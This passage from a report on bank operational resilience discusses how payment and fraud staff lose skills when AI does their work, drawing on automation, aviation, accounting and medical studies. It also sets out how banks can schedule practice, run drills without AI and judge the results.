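Suppose the agent corrects payments so cheaply that the bank begins to accept badly formatted files from new business customers. Stuck payments rise from 50 an hour to 150. Correcting them by hand would take about 39 clerks, and the bank still has eight. If the supplier must give 30 days' notice, customers can bear two days of delay, and hiring and training the other clerks takes six months, the bank would have too few clerks for about five months. The agent has become irreducible in the register of AI uses, although nobody cut a job or closed a fallback.

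The bank can work on any part of the inequality. A six-month transition period in the contract would close the gap in a commercial dispute, but not under sanctions. The bank could also prepare to refuse badly formatted files, which would bring the number back to 50 an hour and make withdrawal possible again. Customers would complain about the refusals, but they would still have a payment service.

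Training time is the hardest part to estimate, because a manager may assume that people who used to do the work still can. An accounting firm that removed its software found that its staff no longer knew how to do the task.

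## Keeping people able to take over

The accountants had lost a program that hardly ever made a mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how people can be badly prepared to work without a machine after it has worked well for years. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep temperatures and flows steady, but much of her argument also applies to a payments desk.

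### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may be a beginner again. Operators also tend to be needed when something unusual has happened, which makes the job harder than it was under manual control.

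Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They gain it by trying things and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She noted a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

An operator who takes over suddenly also has to act with very little information about what is going on. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

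Even motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the staff, it's odd to expect the same staff to check those decisions.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives people so little practice.

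### What pilots kept and what they lost

Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments rather than running her own. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, but only two said they ever practised with all the flying aids off.

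The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. During arrivals without the autopilot or its guidance display, they went off course on only one of 48 assigned courses. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 pilots flew the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. The pilots still knew how to work the older equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

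The researchers also secretly turned off the warning system and made an altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

The study found weak skills, but it had no earlier scores to compare them with, so it didn't measure a decline. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did. Its pilots trained to a good standard and then stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and calculating in their heads, the kind of mental work that makes up nearly all of a payment clerk's job.

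### The accounting firm

The accountants' case is closer to payments. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees. The firm used a specialised program to calculate how much its clients' cars, machinery and other assets lost in value each year, and to fill in the tax forms. Nothing in the study suggests that the program learned from data, so the firm probably lost deterministic software.

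In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people. The accountants later noticed that the balance sheets didn't match. For two years nobody had allocated certain depreciation differences, because the old program had done it automatically and the staff didn't know it needed doing. During the changeover, the function had been mentioned only as a "luxury feature" the company could do without.

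One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another had never learned. They taught themselves by comparing their calculations with the old program's records. They also wrote manuals, took courses and paid the old supplier for advice.

The company had tried to prevent this by appointing one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others (Rinta-Kahila, 2023, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*). The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. One recalled tuning out during training because the software already had the rules built in.

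The evidence comes from what people remembered in interviews, and the 2018 paper found only three employees who had used both systems. Nobody tested their skills. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency. The manager may well be right about the software. The company could have kept it for years and still asked someone to do one client's accounts by hand every few months, which would have exposed the missing step before the changeover.

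### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known measurement of whether using AI erodes people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 1,443 patients whom doctors at four Polish centres examined without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but its size is very uncertain.

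The two groups were different patients, and other things may have changed at the centres. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have looked less carefully once they were used to software pointing things out. There is also contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result "a reassuring signal".

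If a bank's fraud model goes down, its reviewers will miss the same payments whether they have lost the skill of spotting fraud or only the habit of looking for it. The cause therefore matters less to the bank than to a scientist, but it may affect the remedy, since a habit should come back faster than a skill.

### What the 2026 papers measure and what they model

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention. Even clerks who pay attention to the repair agent's proposals get little practice working out a correction themselves.

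Two other papers put numbers on the problem, but the numbers come mostly from models. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, represent skill as a number between 0 and 1. Leaving out a small term for relearning from scratch, their equation is:

change in skill = learning rate × skill × (1 − skill) × share of work done by hand − forgetting rate × skill × share of work given to AI

Learning depends on existing skill, so someone who has lost nearly all of it recovers very slowly. In the simulations, skill collapses once the AI reaches about 85% of an expert's ability. Park and colleagues call this threshold a hypothesis, with good reason. To set the forgetting rate for aviation, for example, they treat a test that 38% of pilots failed as a 38% loss of skill, although a pilot who narrowly fails may have lost very little.

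They also find that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill, but that leaves skill at 0.31 instead of 0.16, which is still poor. Keeping it above 0.5 requires doing 40% of tasks without AI. A bank shouldn't use these figures to set its practice hours.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much staff practice to pay for. With a weak automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, those figures are 99.3% and 21.5%, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. The model's parameters are invented for illustration. Even though the organisation counts the full cost of every missed error, cutting practice is still its cheapest choice on average. A bank that wants people to cope on the first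 day of an outage therefore has to set a minimum level of skill, since ordinary cost-cutting won't produce one.

Gan and Gan also propose a way to measure that skill, which nobody has yet validated. People judge cases with known answers, some containing planted errors, while the AI is unavailable. The score is

d′ = z(share of bad cases flagged) − z(share of good cases flagged)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one reviewer flags 90 of 100 frauds but also 40 of 100 honest payments, and another flags 80 frauds and 5 honest payments. The first catches more fraud but scores about 1.5, while the second scores about 2.5 and is much better at telling the two apart. With 100 cases of each type, the typical error in a score is about 0.25, so a test this size can separate these two reviewers but would miss a small decline.

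### What payment staff should practise

If clerks are like pilots, they will quickly relearn how to type a payment into a form, so practice time should go to judgement. Clerks should practise diagnosing stuck payments, judging fraud alerts without a score, and choosing which payments to send when the balance won't cover them all. Engineers should practise finding faults without their AI assistant. The ordinary software stays on during these exercises, and a shorter, less frequent exercise can cover paper forms.

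No study has established how often a payment clerk needs to practise. The 1971 experiment found serious forgetting after four months, and regulators in other industries use similar periods. Gan and Gan report that US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the preceding 90 days. A reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and one who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Monthly practice is a reasonable start, because a clerk who misses two sessions in a row still practises again after about 90 days. Long-serving clerks should practise too, because in a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted how well pilots flew manually better than total experience did.

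Old payments are the best material for clerks to practice on, because the bank already knows which were fraudulent and which corrections were right. The bank can replay them on computers that can't send money, and add faults that happen too rarely for clerks to learn about them from daily work. The faults should change every month, or clerks will memorize them and not learn how to handle new ones.

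To hide the AI's assessment from clerks, the software should remove its score from the screen and shuffle the alerts. If the model normally puts the riskiest alerts at the top, clerks can infer its assessment from the order. Clerks should write down an answer before they see the model's, because people tend to agree with a suggestion they have already read.

Replayed payments lack the pressure of real ones, so a clerk can also correct one real, non-instant payment a day without seeing the agent's proposal. A colleague can then compare the clerk's correction with the agent's before the payment leaves. By the earlier figures, this takes the clerk about seven extra minutes a day.

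### A rota for 40 people

Suppose a team of 40 repairs payments and reviews fraud alerts around the clock. Each person practises for two hours a month.

| Part of the session | Minutes | Team hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct five stuck payments from scratch | 50 | 400 |
| Judge five fraud alerts without scores | 30 | 240 |
| Solve one rare problem, such as a shortage of cash | 20 | 160 |
| Go through the answers | 20 | 160 |
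| Total | 120 | 960 |

Ten people practise each week, in five pairs, so no more than two are away from the desk at once. The few days left over each month are for anyone who missed a session. Preparing the cases takes one person one day a month, or 90 hours a year, bringing the annual total to 1,050 hours. At €400 for a 7.5-hour day, that costs €56,000. If each person works 35 hours a week for 46 weeks, practice and preparation take about 1.6% of the team's time. Having everyone make one real correction a day would add roughly 1,070 hours a year.

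The bank can also use the sessions to score the team. Forty people judging five alerts each cover 200 alerts a month. If half of those are known frauds, this matches the size of the test described above, so the bank gets a usable team score every month. Each clerk judges only 60 alerts a year, which is too few to rank individuals, and a manager who tried to rank them would give people a reason to avoid the sessions.

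### People who never did the work by hand

Practice can't maintain a skill that someone never learned. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results about hand control depend on pilots having had thorough initial training, and that pilots who train differently in future may not keep the skill as well. A bank that hires clerks after introducing a repair agent should therefore teach them the work before giving them the agent.

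A new clerk could spend the first two weeks beside an experienced colleague, explaining each correction aloud before making it. She would then spend a month correcting replayed payments by herself, seeing the right answer after each one. She would get access to the agent once she passed the same test as her colleagues, and would join the monthly sessions from then on. Six weeks is a guess, so her test result should determine when she is ready.

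The bank needs to do this while it still employs people who remember the manual work. Those people should also write the manual, including the steps that the software now does without anyone noticing. One way to find those steps is to ask an experienced clerk to process a batch entirely by hand and compare every field with the software's result.

### Skilled people on every shift

A bank can employ many skilled people and still have none at work on a Sunday night. In its register of AI uses, it should count only people who have practised in the last 90 days and passed the test. At least two of them should be present on every shift, one to make decisions and one to check them. A large outage needs many more, but these two can keep the urgent work going while others travel in. They should also do some of the day's real work by hand, so that they already know the current state of the system,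 which Bainbridge's operators came in early to learn.

If each person has a 10% chance of being absent, and the bank runs 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, the rota works out like this:

| Skilled people on the rota for each shift | Shifts a year with fewer than two present |
|---|---|
| 2 | 208 |
| 3 | 31 |
| 4 | 4 |

A flu outbreak would make these numbers worse, because many people would be absent at the same time. Keeping four people on duty at all hours takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 22 employees after allowing for holidays.

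The bank also has to allow for the time it takes to replace skilled staff. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation loses 10% of its skill each period and new training first helps four periods later, so it has to start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³). If a tenth of the bank's skilled staff left or fell out of practice every quarter, and replacements took a year, it would need 31 people at the start to have 22 in the last quarter before the replacements were ready. Keeping all 40 in practice covers this with nine to spare.

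### Could AI train people faster?

Relying on an AI tutor to retrain people when the need arises would save the €56,000, but the tutor may be unavailable for the same reason as the fraud model, and retraining that starts on the day of the outage can't help with that day's payments. A manager might reasonably be drawn to this option because a tutor can invent cases, answer questions at any hour and explain a mistake as often as a clerk likes.

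AI is more useful for training staff beforehand, provided it doesn't do the exercises for them. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 17% lower than others on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the drop. This suggests that a well-designed AI tutor needn't harm learning, but not that it makes learning faster. A bank could use AI to write practice cases and explanations, have an experienced clerk check them, and store them where staff can open them without the AI.

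A harder objection to answer is that deskilling may be smaller than the studies suggest. The Polish result may be partly due to workload or the mix of patients, the accounting case relies on a few people's memories, and the pilot study had no earlier scores for comparison. Companies also have good reasons to let some skills go. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues themselves question whether a manual skill is worth keeping if the work is moving steadily towards automation. For low-criticality tasks, the bank can accept that argument and stop practising.

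For critical tasks, the bank can measure how much its own staff forget. It could choose 20 of the 40 staff at random to practise monthly and have the other 20 practise quarterly, then test everyone at the end of the year on ten alerts they haven't seen before. Each group would judge 200 alerts, enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one. If the scores were close, the bank could run the comparison for another year before cutting anyone's practice.

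## Testing the plan and judging it

Forty clerks who score well on practice cases could still fail as a group during an outage. Their logins might have expired, the fixed rules might reject half the day's files, or the duty manager might hesitate to use the kill switch. Galletti and Goldman suggest that boards ask whether realistic tests support their confidence that they could operate without a particular AI system.

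Many banks already pay specialists to attack their computers. Baudino, of the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes these penetration tests, which look for a way into live systems, from stress tests, which assume that the defences have failed and examine how a firm responds and recovers. A test of working without AI is closer to a stress test because it starts with the AI already gone.

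### Four tests, from a discussion to a day without AI

The cheapest test is a discussion exercise, in which managers say what they would do as someone reads out events. It can expose a missing phone number, a dispute over who may stop the model, or two fallbacks that need the same twenty people. Its main risk is false confidence, because it can't show how fast anyone works.

Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026) explains that a one-day exercise creates realistic stress at low cost but mostly tests immediate reactions. A longer exercise gives people time to try different approaches and reflect on them, but costs too much to repeat often. One day is enough to rehearse using a kill switch, but a plan to leave a supplier within 30 days needs a longer exercise.

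The next step is to replay a past day's payments, at their original speed, on computers that can't send money. This shows whether the whole team can keep up without AI and how much fraud it misses. The bank should score only cases that a customer or investigator has confirmed, because it may never have learned whether a payment its model blocked was really fraudulent. If it counted every blocked payment as fraud, every block would look correct, and a clerk who correctly released an honest payment would be marked wrong. A replay also puts customers' data on another set of computers, which need the same protection as the live ones.

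After that, the bank can run part of its live traffic without AI. Suppose the large bank from the discussion of fraud checks sends a random 5% of its payments through its full fallback for a day. The extra fraud would cost only about €200. The bank would also refuse about 750 honest payments because of the cap on payments to new payees, at a cost of about €3,700, so customers would notice the test mainly through refusals. To keep the workload per reviewer realistic with so few alerts, the bank would have to cut the number of reviewers to 5% as well, or about three people. The phone lines would still be much quieter than in a real outage.

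The most realistic test is a full business day with the AI off for everyone. It would cost this bank about €79,000, nearly all from refusing legitimate payments, and more if criminals learned the date. The bank should start with a quiet day, decide beforehand what would make it abandon the test, and keep the model ready to restart. It should leave the end of a month for a later test.

A full day without the model can reveal dependencies missing from the register, because any forgotten program that calls the model will stop working. It's better to block the connection and have the model score the stored payments the next day for comparison. If the model scored payments in the background during the test, the forgotten program would keep working too.

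During the test, the engineers should find and repair a planted fault without their AI assistant. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports industry advice that firms may need to fix security weaknesses in days instead of weeks. A bank needs to know before an attack whether its engineers can do this without a coding assistant.

### The ECONS II live trial

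These four tests remove only the AI and leave the ordinary software running. On 11 March 2026, the euro area's central banks rehearsed for the loss of ordinary computers by running a live trial of ECONS II, their emergency facility for critical payments when T2 is down.

The trial ran from 9:00 to 15:00 in the live environment. Körner describes a plan to settle real payments for CLS, the foreign exchange settlement service, and for EURO1 and STEP2, two privately run euro payment systems. Danish institutions also took part, settling in kroner. Critical participants had to take part, as did any others that settle very critical payments. At the end, ECONS II was to send the balances back to T2.

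Körner reported in June that all the operational procedures worked, although minor technical problems slightly delayed the opening and closing of ECONS II. This is good evidence that staff can open the facility, settle real payments in it and close it again. The published results don't include the number of payments settled, so it isn't clear whether staff could manage many more than the few dozen in February 2025.

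The trial was also easier than a real failure. Participants knew the date at least three weeks ahead, and the other live services kept running, so the trial probably didn't recreate the shortage of usable collateral in 2025. It ended three hours before T2's normal closing time, so nobody had to close the business day in ECONS II. One member of an ECB advisory group thought closing the day there might disrupt banks' own systems more than a late closing of T2, according to the ECB's *Meeting of the Advisory Group on Market Infrastructures for Payments (AMI-Pay)* (2026). Another warned that when T2 resumes, it might receive instructions for payments that ECONS II has already settled. A future trial could plant a few such duplicates, provided the operators can stop them before any money moves.

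Critical participants must now also test their contingency connections in live operations every six months. This is sensible because large trials can't be held often, and a connection can break the week after one.

### Testing many banks and their suppliers together

A bank that tests alone usually assumes that its suppliers and other banks are working normally. Danmarks Nationalbank and the Danish financial supervisor challenged that assumption in 2025 with a test for 11 organisations, including companies that run banks' computer systems. In the scenario, which concerned securities trading rather than payments, attackers had altered trading data for weeks before anyone noticed, so the backups might be wrong too.

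The participants found it hard to run their own crisis plans while helping to coordinate the sector's response, because both needed staff at the same time. They also had different priorities and different views of when their part of the system was ready to reopen. A bank's staffing plan should therefore set aside people for the sector's calls and not count on them to repair payments.

The UK holds a market-wide simulation called SIMEX every two years. In 2018, participants joined remotely and discussed a worsening cyber attack on conference calls, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise*. Afterwards they wrote down how they would handle a long outage at a very large bank. FIN's *BoE reports on 2018 cyber simulation exercise* (2019) says that 29 major firms and market operators took part and differed widely in their willingness to suspend services. Those differences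 could cause trouble for the rest of the market, and no firm could have found them by testing on its own. The 2024 exercise simulated a failure that required the whole sector to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024).

A stress test that began in April 2026 explores the loss of a cloud provider and other suppliers. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the scenario is aligned with the 2026 SIMEX exercise, and the findings will be published in summer 2027. Part of the scenario already happened on a smaller scale in October, when customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who reported problems during a Google Cloud outage, according to King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*.

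The Bank of England plans to invite unregulated institutions to its stress tests as observers and advisers, which could let cloud and AI companies take part. It would be more useful to give them a task, such as restoring a service or telling twenty banks which one will be reconnected first.

UK firms can turn to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together about 25 firms and public bodies, for scenarios. The 2026 edition of its scenario library includes AI scenarios. Using CMORG's tools is optional, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*. ORX's *Reference Scenario Portfolio* has 106 examples, including failures of models, technology and suppliers. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* quotes an April letter in which Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said the Bank was working to include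 AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. UK Finance says the emphasis is on disruption at many firms at once and on shorter times to respond.

A scenario taken from a library still needs local detail. "AI supplier unavailable" might become "fraud scoring and the engineers' assistant, which use the same model, both stop at 16:40 on the last Friday of the month".

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that in a recent simulation many plans "carefully designed in isolation fell apart when put into practice", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis*. The FCA had already published lessons from an exercise with the Ministry of Defence that involved false satellite signals and damaged undersea cables. Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that firms often didn't realise how many such systems they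 shared.

### What 12 successful drills prove

Suppose a bank runs one drill a month for a year and all 12 succeed. If the plan really failed 22% of the time, each drill would have a 78% chance of success, and 12 successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22%. For n successful drills, the general formula is:

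upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successful drills, with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

With one failure in 12 drills, the limit rises to about 34%. The bank should write down what counts as a failure before the first drill, or managers may later dismiss a bad result as a "learning exercise".

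Running 59 monthly drills would take almost five years, and by then the bank would have different staff and software. The bank can learn faster by testing parts of the plan separately. If someone calls the on-call team at a random hour every week for a year and gets an answer all 52 times, the failure rate for that step is probably below 6%. The bank still needs full drills, because steps that pass their own tests can fail when they are run together.

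The formula also assumes that the drills are independent. Twelve drills on Tuesday mornings with the same eight clerks are closer to one drill repeated, and they give no evidence about an outage on a Sunday night. Choosing the dates and shifts at random helps, but a real outage may still be harder than any of the drills.

### What to measure

An assessor should ask for five measurements, illustrated here with the bank whose AI agent repairs 50 stuck payments an hour. In the bank's test, fixed rules and eight clerks have to repair the same 500 payments in a ten-hour day.

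**Time to first payment** is measured from when the AI stops to when the first repaired payment leaves the bank. It includes the period before the clerks have logged in, because that is when things are most likely to go wrong.

**Payments per hour** should include the slowest hour as well as the average, since staff who make 70 repairs an hour in the morning and 30 in the afternoon may be getting tired. The assessor also needs the names of everyone who worked. If the bank gave a customer a temporary overdraft instead of making a payment, it should count that separately. The Bank of England accepts such credit as a way to reduce harm, but the bank still has to send the original payment.

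**The error rate** is easier to judge the more repairs the bank checks. Say the bank wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 3% are wrong, or 15 a day, which is within the 20 misdirected payments it can tolerate. If it checks 300 repairs, it can allow only three errors, and a desk with a true error rate of 1% would fail about a third of the time. If it checks all 500, it can allow eight, and the same desk would fail only about 7% of the time. At three minutes each, the full check takes 25 hours, which is worth it to avoid failing a good desk.

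**Unexplained differences** are those left after reconciliation with the central bank's statement. There should be none, because even a small difference can result from large errors that nearly cancel out.

To test **traceability**, the auditor picks 60 of a day's payments at random and traces each one without AI. If all 60 trails are complete, probably fewer than 5% of that day's trails are broken. At 15 minutes per payment, the test takes two working days.

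### Who should judge

The team that runs the fallback shouldn't judge its own test. Internal auditors are the obvious choice for regular drills because they know the systems and can attend at night without needing a contract. But they work for the same bank and may find it awkward to fail a plan the board has just praised.

Supervisors have more power and can compare banks, so they might notice that five banks plan to hire the same contractors in an emergency. They can't attend every drill, though. UK firms write their own resilience assessments, and supervisors review them, including the details and results of scenario tests. A supervisor should also ask for the original logs, since a summary can leave out an hour when the test went badly. Supervisors may soon examine resilience more closely. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And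 Resilience* (2026) reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority will give operational and cyber resilience "materially greater weight" in its supervision.

An outside assessor may notice problems that the bank's own staff miss, but may hesitate to fail a bank that chooses and pays it. The UK's CBEST programme, which simulates cyber attacks on financial firms, partly addresses this by allowing only accredited providers to carry out the simulation. Tests without AI could use a similar arrangement, with the supervisor approving the assessor and the bank paying.

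Internal audit could reasonably watch every drill, while an outside assessor runs one full test a year, choosing the shift and drawing the samples. Both would send their results directly to the supervisor.

Advance notice is the hardest condition to judge. It makes a test easier, but running a full day with real money and no AI would be reckless without some preparation. The bank can announce the full-day test and keep the short drills secret, for example by stopping the repair agent for an hour on a date that only the auditor and one executive know. If the first payment takes 12 minutes in announced tests and 50 in secret ones, the bank should plan for 50.

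### An acceptance table

These pass marks are for the repair desk, and other services would need marks based on their own impact tolerances. The desk has to meet all its marks, because fast work doesn't make up for missing money.

| What to judge | Evidence | Pass mark | Common ways to fake a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is off | Network records, suppliers' confirmation, an observer in the room | No use of any model during the test | Leaving AI on inside a bought product; clerks using chatbots on their own phones |
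| Time to first payment | System times for the stop and the first release | 30 minutes, including in a secret drill | Announcing the date; starting the clock late |
| Payments per hour | Payment log and staff list | 50 on average and at least 40 in every hour, with only the eight clerks on the rota | Borrowing extra staff; saving hard cases for the next day |
| Error rate | A check of all 500 repairs by people outside the team | No more than eight wrong | Correcting errors before the check; letting the team mark its own work |
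| Unexplained differences | Reconciliation with the central bank's statement | None by the end of the next working day | Writing off small amounts; moving them to a temporary account |
| Audit trail | 60 payments that the auditor draws at random | All 60 traced without AI | Letting the team choose the sample; filling in missing records afterwards |
| Return to normal | A search for repeated payments after the AI restarts | No payment made twice | Ending the test before the AI restarts |
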